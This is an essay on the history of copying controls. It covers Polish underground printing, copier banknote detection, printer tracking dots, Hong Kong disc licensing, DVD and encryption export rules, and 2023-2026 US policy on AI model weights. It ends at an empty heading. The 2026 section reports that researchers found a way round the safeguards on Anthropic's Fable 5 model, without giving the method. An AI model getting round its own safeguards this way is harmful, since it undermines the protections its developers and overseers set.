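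Other smugglers sent equipment through Sweden in containers marked as tractor parts or fish products. One refrigerated lorry had a hidden compartment that could hold ten offset printers, which were faster than duplicators and produced clearer pages. Like the smugglers who supplied eighteenth-century France, they sometimes failed. The Week's *The CIA Book Club* reports that in March 1984 customs officers at the port of Świnoujście noticed that a lorry was smaller inside than it should have been. They found 800 books and pamphlets, printing presses and walkie-talkies behind a false wall.

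The CIA paid for part of this supply. Kozłowski, reviewing a book by Seth Jones based on declassified documents, puts the cost of the CIA's programme for Solidarity at about $20 million between 1983 and 1991. In 1983 the CIA spent $2 million, including $300,000 for printing material. The rest paid for such things as communications equipment, propaganda and help for prisoners' families, so only part of the $20 million was for publishing.

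CIA officers worked through intermediaries and avoided recruiting activists inside Poland, because proof of American control could have ruined the activists. New Eastern Europe (2019) reports that the agency lost control of the money and equipment once it handed them over. One important intermediary refused to tell the CIA which routes he used. Zbigniew Bujak, a leader of the underground, later denied taking CIA money but said he had accepted help from foreign trade unions and charities.

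The CIA also had a separate programme that sent books to the Soviet bloc. In a CIA (2025) journal, the agency's chief historian estimates that this programme delivered up to 10 million volumes between 1956 and 1991. The historian describes the book programme and the support for Polish publishers as complementary but distinct, and criticises a recent account for blurring the distinction.

Congress provided money openly through the National Endowment for Democracy, which supports political groups abroad. Kozłowski puts the Endowment's contribution at $9 million between 1984 and 1989, and Domber puts it at just under $10 million. European trade unions also contributed. Couriers could hardly bring back signed receipts, so *Tygodnik Mazowsze* printed coded thank-you notes to tell donors that their money had arrived.

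### Why Poland published so much more

Foreign supply cannot explain how the Polish network began. Émigrés helped provide the first few duplicators, but when the CIA programme started, underground publishers had been working for seven years and had already reached a mass audience. Western money mattered more after 1981, when the police were arresting people and seizing equipment. The underground publisher Konstanty Gebert told Domber, "We could not have done it on our own." Gebert was in a good position to judge, but nobody can know how much Poles would have raised without American help.

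Duplicators made large print runs possible, but Movement's experience shows that having them was not enough. A duplicator is harder to hide than a typewriter and uses a lot of paper. Its owner also needs many more people to store, carry and sell the copies, and any of them might inform the police. Soviet dissidents would have faced greater risks if they had tried to print on the same scale.

Polish publishers could find those helpers more easily. Poles had run a large underground press during the German occupation, when one newspaper printed 44,000 copies of an issue. The Catholic Church had kept some independence from the communist state, and repeated workers' protests had given intellectuals and factory workers a common cause. In 1978 the dissident Adam Michnik said that independent publishing would be hard to imagine without wide public support.

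The police were also less severe than in the Soviet Union. In the 1970s Poland's leaders worried that they would lose Western loans if repression was harsh. The security service often preferred to plant agents in the underground rather than destroy it, and some of these agents ran publishing houses. Sowiński's *Wojna na znużenie*, a study of NOWA in the 1980s, attributes the publisher's survival to the limits on police action, the persistence of its activists and support from émigrés.

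Public support and mild policing are hard to separate because each strengthened the other. A government that feared strikes had reason to be cautious, and its caution encouraged more people to help. Together, public support and mild policing probably explain more of the difference than the number of machines does, since Polish publishers began with about five duplicators.

Polish controls still did some damage. The number of underground factory newsletters in the region around Warsaw fell from 44 in 1983 to 26 in 1985. Public enthusiasm had faded by then, but the editors also had trouble getting news from inside the factories. Managers tended to dismiss the workers who printed the newsletters, and they gradually lost touch with their former colleagues.

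## Controls built into copiers, discs and software, 1980s to 2000s

Democratic governments usually had manufacturers build copying controls into their products, where most owners would not notice them. They seldom tried to register copying machines or lock them up. In the mid-1980s, the Japanese-American company Fuji-Xerox was developing colour copiers that secretly marked every page.

### Banknotes that copiers refuse

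Central banks had long printed notes with fine lines that turned into coarse patterns on a poor copy. *Software detection of banknote images* (Murdoch, 2006) explains that this stopped working once copiers could reproduce the lines sharply. Manufacturers then added a detector to colour copiers. According to *The EURion Constellation* (Kuhn, 2002), it looks for five circles, each a millimetre across and usually yellow, but sometimes green or orange. The copier searches the blue part of the scanned image, where the circles stand out best, and checks whether they form the right shape. If they do, it does not copy the page. Murdoch's *Software Detection of Currency* reports that the copier he tested blocked everything that had the circles and nothing else.

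Home scanners and printers posed a bigger problem because there were so many of them. In May 2000 the central bank governors of the Group of Ten industrial countries authorised work on a system for personal computers. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), a group of central banks and note printers, developed the system, and several leading manufacturers adopted it. According to the trade publication Currency News, it dates from 2004 and relies on a digital watermark, a pattern hidden in the note's artwork. When a program or printer finds the watermark, it stops and alerts the user. The group has not disclosed how the detection works.

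In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the CBCDG describes adoption as voluntary, promises that users will notice no difference in performance, and says the system does not track anyone. It also says that some countries were considering legislation, purchasing preferences and import restrictions. The prospect of these measures gave manufacturers a good reason to adopt the system.

Home equipment changed who made counterfeit money. *Is That Real?* (2006), a study by the US National Research Council, found that digital equipment produced less than 1 per cent of the counterfeits detected in the United States in 1995 and 54 per cent in 2005. Many of the new counterfeiters were amateurs, with a median age of perhaps eighteen, who worked alone and made a few notes at a time. Yet the value of fake notes passed stayed at around $40 million to $50 million a year, and only about five in every million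 US notes were counterfeit.

The Council believed that blocks in printers and software deterred casual counterfeiters but would not stop a determined hacker. It gave much of the credit for the low rate to the US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting and won convictions in more than 90 per cent of its cases. Rates in other countries support this view. About 160 in every million British pound notes and about 1,000 in every million Canadian notes were fake, although people in both countries could buy the same makes of copier and printer. Some currencies may have carried the circles earlier than others, but differences in policing, note design and how careful cashiers were probably mattered too.

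A counterfeiter also has to persuade somebody to accept the note. Shops, banks and the police handed in 80 per cent of the amateurs' notes, usually after someone spotted them at or near the till, so the block in the printer did not have to stop every attempt. Smuggled books and underground newspapers faced no similar check, because their readers wanted them.

### Yellow dots

Police also wanted to trace existing copies. In 1971 activists burgled an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent copies of its files to newspapers. According to Anzuoni's *Tracing Paper*, Xerox helped the FBI establish that a Xerox 660 had made the copies. The company also supplied a list of customers who leased that model, then refused to help further. More than 200 agents worked on the case, but the government never prosecuted anyone for the burglary.

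Fuji-Xerox's marks made it possible to identify the individual machine, not only the model. Anzuoni reports that Japan was the first country to require traceable codes in laser printouts. The United States never passed such a law, but people in the industry say American officials made it clear that printers without the codes might be hard to sell there. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* says the Secret Service admitted to a deal with selected manufacturers.

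The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, worked out the code on one line of Xerox printers. The printer covers the page with yellow dots less than a millimetre wide, which are almost invisible on white paper. The dots form a grid in which each row has a value (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 64) and each column represents one piece of information, such as the hour or part of the serial number. An investigator reads a column by adding up the values of the rows that have dots, so dots in the 32 and 16 rows mean 48. The grid repeats across the page, so a torn scrap can be enough to read the code.

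Every page from these printers served as a sample, whereas Romanian offices had to type out a new one from each typewriter every year. As with a typewriter, a match identified the machine but not its user. In 1998 a study group set up by the central banks noted that manufacturers would help identify particular copiers at no extra cost.

The public learned about the dots in 2004, when the Dutch journalist Wilbert de Vries reported that railway police were using them to find a gang that forged train tickets, although the dots were designed to protect banknotes. They appear on leaflets and leaked documents as well as forgeries, and in 2008 the European commissioner for justice warned that such tracking might violate the right to privacy.

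The best-known suspected use of the dots involved Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency who mailed a secret report to the news site The Intercept in 2017. The site sent the agency a scan to verify, and the scan showed yellow dots. Anzuoni points out that neither the Justice Department nor the FBI mentioned them when announcing the arrest. In its court statement, the FBI relied on computer records showing that six people had printed the report and that one of them, Winner, had emailed the site. The dots may have confirmed the finding, but the agency could have identified Winner without them.

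In 2018 researchers at the Technical University of Dresden published the most thorough public study of the marks. It covered 1,286 prints from 141 printers made by 18 manufacturers (TU Dresden, *Yellow dots identify printers*, 2018). They found dots from most of the printers and identified four patterns, one of which was new to the public (Help Net Security, *Researchers release app that masks printers’ tracking dots*). The dots recorded the manufacturer, serial number, and date and time of printing. When the team asked why the dots existed, most companies declined to comment, and neither the German central bank nor the CBCDG could explain.

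The researchers also released a program that could read the dots, remove them from scanned pages or scramble the information on new prints. They wanted to protect whistleblowers, but they also saw a legitimate use for the dots. *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents* (Richter, Escher and colleagues, 2018) proposed that investigators combine the dots with other evidence, because a printer's natural flaws usually reveal only its model.

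The program showed that people could defeat a built-in mark once they understood it, but it may not have kept working. When Anzuoni later tried it on pages from two Xerox printers, it found nothing, although ultraviolet light showed dots on at least one page. The manufacturer may have changed its code, or these models may have used a code the researchers had never seen. EFF's *List of Printers Which Do or Do Not Display Tracking Dots* warns that recent colour laser printers probably all carry some tracking code, with or without visible dots.

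EFF knows of no similar codes in other kinds of printer. That is a large gap, because in 2005 counterfeiters in the United States passed $29.2 million in notes from ink-jet printers, compared with $2.2 million from colour copiers and laser printers (figures repeated in the National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes*, 2007). Ink-jets were cheaper and far more common in homes, which could explain most of the difference, though the dots may also have driven some criminals to ink-jets.

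### Hong Kong's disc factories

Music and film companies also wanted control over copying machines. Until the late 1990s most pirate compact discs came from factories, which pressed them from a metal mould called a stamper. A production line in Hong Kong cost several million Hong Kong dollars and could make 30,000 discs a day.

In 1998 Hong Kong began licensing disc factories under its Prevention of Copyright Piracy Ordinance. A manufacturer needs a licence to make discs, including blank ones, and can make them only at the premises named in the licence, which lasts up to three years. The Commissioner of Customs can refuse a licence to anyone convicted of copyright offences, though applicants can appeal. The maximum penalty for making discs without a licence is a fine of HK$500,000 and two years in prison, and it doubles for a repeat offence.

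Each licensed disc manufacturer in Hong Kong gets a code and has to mark it on every disc. The Customs and Excise Department requires the mark to be permanent and visible to the naked eye, so an officer who finds a pirate disc in a shop can see which factory made it. Forging a code is a separate crime. Officers can enter a licensed factory at any reasonable time, search it and take away discs and documents, but they normally need a warrant to search other places. The rules resemble those for English printers in 1662, except that Hong Kong did not limit the number of factories or require anyone to approve what went on the discs.

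*Commerce and Industry*, a chapter of the Hong Kong government's yearbook, shows that the licensed industry kept growing. Hong Kong had 500 registered production lines at the end of 2000 and 738 three years later. Customs officers detected no large-scale illegal pressing in 2003. Licensing was not the only reason, because customs also had a special task force raiding shops, which started in 1999 with 185 officers. The International Intellectual Property Alliance, which represents American copyright industries, reported suspicions in its *2006 Special 301* (2006) submission that some Hong Kong plants were pressing pirate discs for export again.

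Lee, in *CD cheats change tactics after crackdown on large-scale operations*, reports that pirates had meanwhile turned to CD writers, computer drives that record one disc at a time. A writer cost HK$1,000 to HK$2,000 and fitted easily in a flat. Each disc took about fifteen minutes, so thirty writers could make 1,200 discs in ten hours. At that rate, about 310 writers running day and night could match a factory line for HK$310,000 to HK$620,000, far less than the line cost. Someone would have had to keep changing the discs, but the pirates could spread the writers over many flats and lose only a few in each raid. In 2003 officers closed 28 workshops and seized 481 writers.

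Pirates elsewhere were also moving from factories to disc writers. IIPA's *Estimated Optical Disc Production Capacity in 80 Countries/Territories* (2007) counted 1,077 factories in 2006 and reported that better regulation had made "burning" on writers almost the biggest threat from physical piracy. IIPA wanted strict rules for factories, so it had an interest in saying that they worked, but its account matches Hong Kong's. However, it also reported that factories in China, Russia, Thailand, Indonesia and Nigeria were making large numbers of pirate discs.

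The internet then made discs less important. In 2012 Hong Kong's auditors found that Customs was still making around 300 surprise factory inspections a year. Nip and Siu report in *Customs criticised for pursuit of outdated CD and VCD piracy* that the number of factories had dropped from 98 to 26 in thirteen years, so each received about twelve visits a year, four times as many as before. The inspectors found no significant piracy. The factories were still easy to inspect, but much of the copying had moved online. Customs had a computer system to monitor one file-sharing method, BitTorrent, but it did not cover video streaming or other file-sharing sites.

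### One copy, but not a copy of a copy

American record companies worried about home copying before CD writers existed. Digital audio tape, which Japanese companies began selling in 1987, could make perfect copies of CDs. Music loses quality each time it is copied onto ordinary cassette tape, but people could make digital copies from one another's copies without any loss.

Congress settled the dispute with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. The act's text, in Stanford's *Chapter 10. Digital Audio Recording Devices and Media*, bans the sale, import or manufacture of digital audio recorders without the Serial Copy Management System or an equivalent. The system uses a short code that accompanies the music. If the code identifies a recording as a protected original, the recorder copies it but marks the result as a copy, which recorders with the system will not copy again.

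Owners could therefore make as many copies as they liked from an original CD, but their friends could not copy those copies. Samizdat, in the earlier example, spread when enough recipients retyped the text. The American system tried to prevent any recipient from making further copies. In return, the Act protected people from lawsuits for private, non-commercial copying and gave the music industry a small royalty on recorders and blank media.

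Few households bought digital tape recorders. The copying limit may have put some buyers off, but the recorders were also expensive, and legal threats from the music industry had delayed their American release. It is therefore hard to tell how well the limit would have worked in a popular product.

General-purpose computers made the question largely irrelevant. The Act covered devices whose main purpose was recording digital audio, and computers had many other uses. By the late 1990s people could copy a CD to a hard drive, compress the songs and send them to others, and nothing in the computer had to read the copying code. The record companies then tried to stop sales of the Rio, a portable player that took songs from a computer. In June 1999 an appeals court ruled that the Act did not cover the Rio either. As USLegal explains, a player that can only receive files from a computer's hard drive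 does not count as a digital audio recorder. Napster, a service for sharing music files, opened the same month.

### DVD encryption

Film studios wanted a system that would work on computers as well. When they began selling films on DVD in the late 1990s, they scrambled the contents with encryption, which makes data unreadable without a secret number called a key. DVD player manufacturers had to sign a licence to get their keys, and the licence restricted copying features. Each disc had its own key, and the disc carried a separate copy of it encrypted with each player key. In theory, if a manufacturer's key leaked, the studios could leave out the matching copy on later discs, and players using the leaked key could not read them.

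The scheme was vulnerable because every player, including software players for ordinary computers, had to contain a key. In October 1999 a small group that included Jon Lech Johansen, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, released DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption. The group had used a key from a software player whose manufacturer had failed to hide it properly. Other programmers soon showed that the encryption was weak enough for them to calculate more keys, so cancelling the leaked key would no longer have helped. The keys were only 40 bits long, which people often attribute to the export rules of the time.

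The studios sued, and in 2000 a federal judge in New York banned the hacker magazine *2600* from publishing DeCSS or linking to it. An appeals court upheld the ban. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen twice in 2003. By then people had printed the program on T-shirts and copied it to so many websites that no court could have removed it.

The encryption still had some value. American law banned the sale of tools for breaking it, and manufacturers needed a licence, so ordinary DVD players had no copy function. In 2009 a judge stopped the software company RealNetworks from selling a program that saved DVDs to a hard drive. People who would not search for an illegal program were probably more likely to buy or rent another disc. But once one person had copied a film, everyone else could download the copy.

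### Encryption as a munition

The US government restricted exports of encryption because strong encryption could stop its intelligence agencies from reading foreign communications. Until 1996 the government classed most encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence from the State Department.

Officials approved weaker products for export more easily, and the usual limit was a 40-bit key. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. Because of the limit, American software companies often produced two versions. In the mid-1990s Netscape's web browser used 128-bit keys at home and 40-bit keys abroad. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, took eight days to break a message encrypted with the foreign version, using spare time on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

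Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, had already written a program that gave anyone much stronger protection. He released it free in June 1991 as PGP, short for "Pretty Good Privacy". Others posted it on the internet, and people abroad soon had copies. Federal investigators spent three years looking into whether Zimmermann had broken the export law, although convicting him would not have retrieved those copies. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

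Zimmermann's supporters also found a legal way to export PGP. The government did not restrict printed books, so in 1995 MIT Press published the program's source code (the instructions that programmers write and read) as a book. Anyone abroad could buy it, scan the pages and turn them back into a working program. Volunteers in Europe did this in 1997 with books containing a later version. Officials had already decided in 1994, when the engineer Phil Karn asked them about Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, that the book could leave the country freely but a floppy disk containing code printed in it needed a licence.

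This distinction had some logic. Typing or scanning thousands of lines takes time, and one mistake can stop a program from working. But only one person had to do the work, and everybody else could then copy the file. The printed-book exemption delayed PGP's spread very little, since foreign users already had earlier versions.

### Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining how it worked. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence, and officials told him he did. He sued in 1995 with EFF's help, arguing that this was pre-publication licensing, which the First Amendment almost never allows.

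The government replied that it was regulating what the code did, not the ideas in it. Anyone could use a computer to convert the source code automatically into a program that encrypted messages. Bernstein's lawyers answered that programmers also read code to understand and criticise one another's methods, much as mathematicians read equations. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel agreed that source code was speech and ruled against the State Department's licensing system.

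In May 1999, a divided appeals court upheld Patel's later ruling against the successor rules. The majority objected that officials could refuse a licence almost as they pleased, had no firm deadline, and did not have to justify a refusal promptly in court. It limited its decision to source code and did not decide the status of object code, the ones and zeros that computers run but people can hardly read. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool. Model weights are even harder for people to read than object code, so the case does not settle whether they are speech.

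The decision never became a lasting precedent. The appeals court withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger panel could hear the case, and the government then changed the export rules. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code was protected speech but did not decide whether the rules were constitutional. Bernstein's lawsuit ended in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against him.

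### How the export rules ended

The government had begun to relax the rules before the appeals court's decision. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with possible military uses. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain keys. Many companies disliked the idea because foreign customers had little reason to buy a product that the US government could unlock.

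In July 1998 EFF found a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000. Later that year the government dropped the key-recovery condition for products with 56-bit keys and made it easier to sell stronger products to banks and some other industries. In January 2000 it allowed companies to sell consumer encryption of any strength to most countries after a single technical review. Programmers could also publish source code online if they notified the government.

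It is hard to say how much Bernstein's case contributed. Software companies had complained for years about losing sales to foreign competitors, and online shopping needed strong encryption at home and abroad. The lawsuit gave the government another reason to act, because an unfavorable ruling could have limited the government's power over other kinds of software.

The export controls slowed the spread of strong encryption. Through most of the 1990s, foreigners who installed an American browser got weak encryption, but anyone willing to look for PGP could get strong encryption, and the people intelligence agencies most wanted to watch had good reason to look. Some of the damage outlasted the rules, as researchers discovered in 2015 when they found that attackers could trick many websites into using the old export-strength keys, which programmers had never removed.

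### Why the banknote controls lasted

The banknote system is still in use, and Currency News reports that the central banks have extended their watermark contract to the end of 2029. Central banks needed the cooperation of fairly few companies that made copiers, printers and image software. Hong Kong had a similar advantage while copying discs required a factory, but lost it when the equipment became an ordinary computer part. The State Department was in a weaker position, because a programmer anywhere could write encryption software without any special machine.

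Banknotes are also a narrow target. Central banks issue all the genuine ones, so they can mark them for machines to detect. Few people have a good reason to photocopy money, and most never discover that their printer would refuse. Music fans did want to copy their CDs, and encryption rules cost large companies sales, so both restrictions created opponents willing to spend time or money on defeating them. The yellow dots lasted partly because manufacturers kept them secret for about twenty years, which is a less creditable reason.

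These controls differed most in the consequences of a single failure. Someone who gets round the block in a printer still has to print each note and persuade a cashier to take it. Once DeCSS and PGP became public, every copy worked as well as the first, and anyone who had one could make more. A leaked file of model weights is closer to these programs than to a forged banknote, although running a large model requires powerful chips. Few companies make those chips, so some proposals for controlling AI would build limits into the chips.

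## Laws on releasing and exporting model weights, 2023 to 2026

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a group of language models, the largest of which had 65 billion weights. Researchers could apply for the weights, and Meta decided who received them. About a week later somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download all the models. Meta asked websites to take copies down but could not remove those already on people's computers. By mid-March, programmers had the smallest model running on ordinary laptops.

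Meta had relied on its recipients' promises, and a single leak defeated the arrangement. The US government had no say, because developers did not need a licence to train or publish a model. Two senators wrote to Meta in June, complaining that it had taken too few precautions. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, so the leak had evidently not persuaded it to keep its weights private.

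President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, in October 2023, required developers to report on the largest models they trained and on how they protected the weights. It also asked the Commerce Department to study open weights. The department's report, published in July 2024, recommended monitoring the risks but did not recommend limits on release. The European Union's AI Act, adopted the same year, exempts developers of open-source models from some of the paperwork required of other developers, unless the model poses a "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication).

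### The rule of January 2025

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued the first American export control on weights a week before the Biden administration left office. Most of BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) concerned chips, but it also added an entry for weights, 4E091, to the list of goods and technologies that need a licence. As Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) explains, the new control applied to certain advanced closed models. The threshold was 10^26 training operations.

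A data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about a month to reach that number. The threshold was practical because a developer can estimate the figure before anyone has tested what the model can do. But it was a crude guide to danger, because better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computing.

Exporters needed a licence to send such weights to most of the world. Companies based in a short list of allied countries could receive them without one. Those companies could also keep the weights at sites elsewhere if the sites met BIS's security standards, though not in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. If any company, American or foreign, trained a model abroad on chips from the American control list, the weights came under American rules, even after somebody had fine-tuned or compressed them.

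The security standards banned windows in server rooms and required each site to have either guards on patrol at all hours or an alarm system with a response time of fifteen minutes. Operators had to keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used, and to limit how fast data could leave through every connection. If a connection was fast enough to leak the whole file of weights within six months, they had to restrict it to a few narrow functions, such as answering users' requests. For a file of one terabyte (a trillion bytes), this rule applied to any connection faster than about 63 kilobytes a second.

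None of this applied to open weights. Entry 4E091 excluded published weights and those of any closed model less powerful than the best open one. A clause in the security standards also exempted "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". A developer therefore needed a licence to send its weights to one company in Brazil, but not to publish them for the whole world. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the website LessWrong, compares this to restricting access to a factory "while the blueprints are posted online".

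The gap existed partly because export rules had long exempted published information, which is how PGP's supporters exported the program as a book. Requiring a licence to publish would also have invited a constitutional challenge. And the gap mattered little at first, because Meta's largest open-weight model had taken about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, well under half the threshold.

### A rule left on the books

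Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, Donald Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". According to the web version of the announcement, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security had "announced" a rescission, but the PDF has "initiated" instead. Many later accounts nonetheless say that the department rescinded the rule.

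The difference matters because an agency normally must follow a formal process to cancel a regulation. In November 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to review the announcement. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision issued the following May, concluded that the department had not taken the steps needed to cancel the rule, which remained legally in effect. GAO also found that the policy of not enforcing it was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

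The rule was still in the federal code when Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reviewed the subject that summer, and BIS planned to rescind it formally by the end of September. In June 2026, American law contained a detailed control on weights that officials had orders to ignore. When the government decided to restrict two models that month, it used a different power.

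### The order of 12 June 2026

The models belonged to Anthropic, an American developer. In April 2026 Anthropic had announced that its new model Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. It later offered customers a related model, Fable 5, with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. The company was already fighting the Defense Department in court over the department's decision in February to label it a "supply chain risk".

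On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between AI developers and the government. The order stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Another American company, which news reports identified as Amazon, then told senior officials that researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

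*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of what followed. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the flaw made the model usable as a cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had exposed only a few minor weaknesses, which the government already knew about and other companies' models could also find. Neither side has published enough for outsiders to judge how serious the flaw was.

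At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company immediately needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5, or to make either available to any foreigner anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

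The government relaxed the order two weeks later. In a second letter, dated 26 June, it let "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence, and allowed Anthropic's foreign staff to work with it again. *The Once and Future Fable 5*, a blog post from that week, reports that more than 100 American institutions had regained access to Mythos. Fable remained unavailable. The Commerce Department withdrew the whole directive on 30 June, eighteen days after issuing it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

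No earlier control on copying had worked as fast as this order. The KGB had needed fifteen years to close one typewritten periodical, because it had to find the people who made the copies. Anthropic ran every authorised copy of its models and could turn them off in an evening. If it had published the weights, the order could not have disabled anybody's copy. The order was directed at foreigners but also cut off Americans.

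### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Such a letter takes effect immediately and does not require public consultation. The department had often sent them to chip companies about sales to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out that nobody had used one to bar every foreigner before.

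The letter relied on a law that allows temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation about military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that officials had some factual basis for worrying about those services, given what the models could reportedly do. That worry does not explain why a Canadian lawyer needed a licence.

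Even if the models were a controlled technology, the department had to show that letting a foreigner use one amounted to exporting it. Under export law, a company makes a "deemed export" to a foreigner's home country if it "releases" controlled technology to that person inside the United States.

Handing over weights would probably pass this test. But Anthropic's customers never received the weights, so a control on weights alone would have affected mainly the company's foreign employees. Rozenshtein notes that those employees might have included some of the people needed to fix the flaw.

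Most of the guidance suggests that ordinary use of a model is not a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that a customer sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, design or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology did not count as a release. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of software as outside export controls. The 2025 rule also did not restrict remote access to AI models. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power, though legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove a doubt.

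The government could answer that access to a model gives away the technology indirectly, because a rival can distil the model from enough questions and answers. The Harvard essay compares this to object code, the form of a program that computers run. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to the source code, yet under the regulations, giving a foreigner object code is expressly not a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation is a weak reason to treat every answer from a model as an export.

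Rozenshtein suggests a third approach, based on the models' answers. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for attacking computers, so an answer containing such information might itself be an export. This would give the government a reason to control dangerous answers, but very few of Fable's answers can have contained such information. The letter named the two models, not particular outputs. To justify a complete ban on this basis, officials would have had to show that Anthropic's filters could not be relied on to stop the dangerous answers.

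Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the order a week later without conceding that it had. Mayer Brown warned that, on a broad reading, the order's reasoning could apply to any AI product that foreigners use over the internet.

### Approval without a licensing law

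On 26 June, the day of the second letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked for the limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the delay "bad news" for users. On 8 July, the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that requests of this kind are voluntary in name only, because every company knows what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is a liberal opponent of Trump, but its description fits the order of events. It accepts that a president may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, but objects that without published rules, officials could give one political party early access to a new model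 and refuse the other. The administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing new models in early August and declined to publish it.

A few days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. He wanted outside experts to assess the models first, and wanted protection against political favouritism. The June order had neither safeguard. People could therefore support licensing and still object to how the government had acted.

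Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that the new guidelines exempt American open-weight models. If so, the review lets officials ask a company to delay a model that it could later switch off, but does not cover models that nobody could recall after release. The reason is hard to know because the framework is secret. The administration may have thought that American open models were too weak to worry about, or it may have wanted more of them to compete with China's.

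### The argument over Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model yet published. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that even sceptical observers were impressed. American officials responded within a week. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could impose sanctions on Chinese developers of open models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 by distilling one of Anthropic's models.

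The proposed sanctions would have been a new approach, because they were meant to keep Americans from using foreign weights, while the 2025 rule was meant to stop American weights from going abroad. SiliconANGLE reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would in effect have required American companies to get a licence to use the Chinese companies' models.

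Much of the American industry objected. Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, argues that open models let small companies and universities build on advanced AI without paying the highest prices for every task. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* reports that the letter had reached 77 signatories, including AMD, Cisco, GitHub and SpaceX. OpenAI and Google were not among the first signatories but signed a few days later. Anthropic and Amazon did not sign.

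Amodei published Anthropic's position separately, writing that the company had never asked for a ban on open weights and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He wanted export controls on powerful chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for the most capable models, whether open or closed. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, replied that these measures would remove most of what made open models good. He also noted that Anthropic had never released an open-weight model.

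Both companies had money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with free ones. Nvidia sells chips, which people need to run the models they download. But their stated positions were closer than the quarrel suggested, because neither supported a general ban.

The disagreement over what a safety test would mean for an open model is harder to resolve, because developers can fix or withdraw a closed model after release but not an open one. A compulsory test with a pass mark would therefore work as pre-publication licensing for open weights, even if the law applied the same test to all developers.

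Some writers wanted the government to help American developers produce better open models. Hedlin argued in September that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority because otherwise people around the world would build on Chinese ones. A restriction on American releases would do nothing about K3, just as France's limit on printers did nothing about presses in Switzerland.

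### China's own controls

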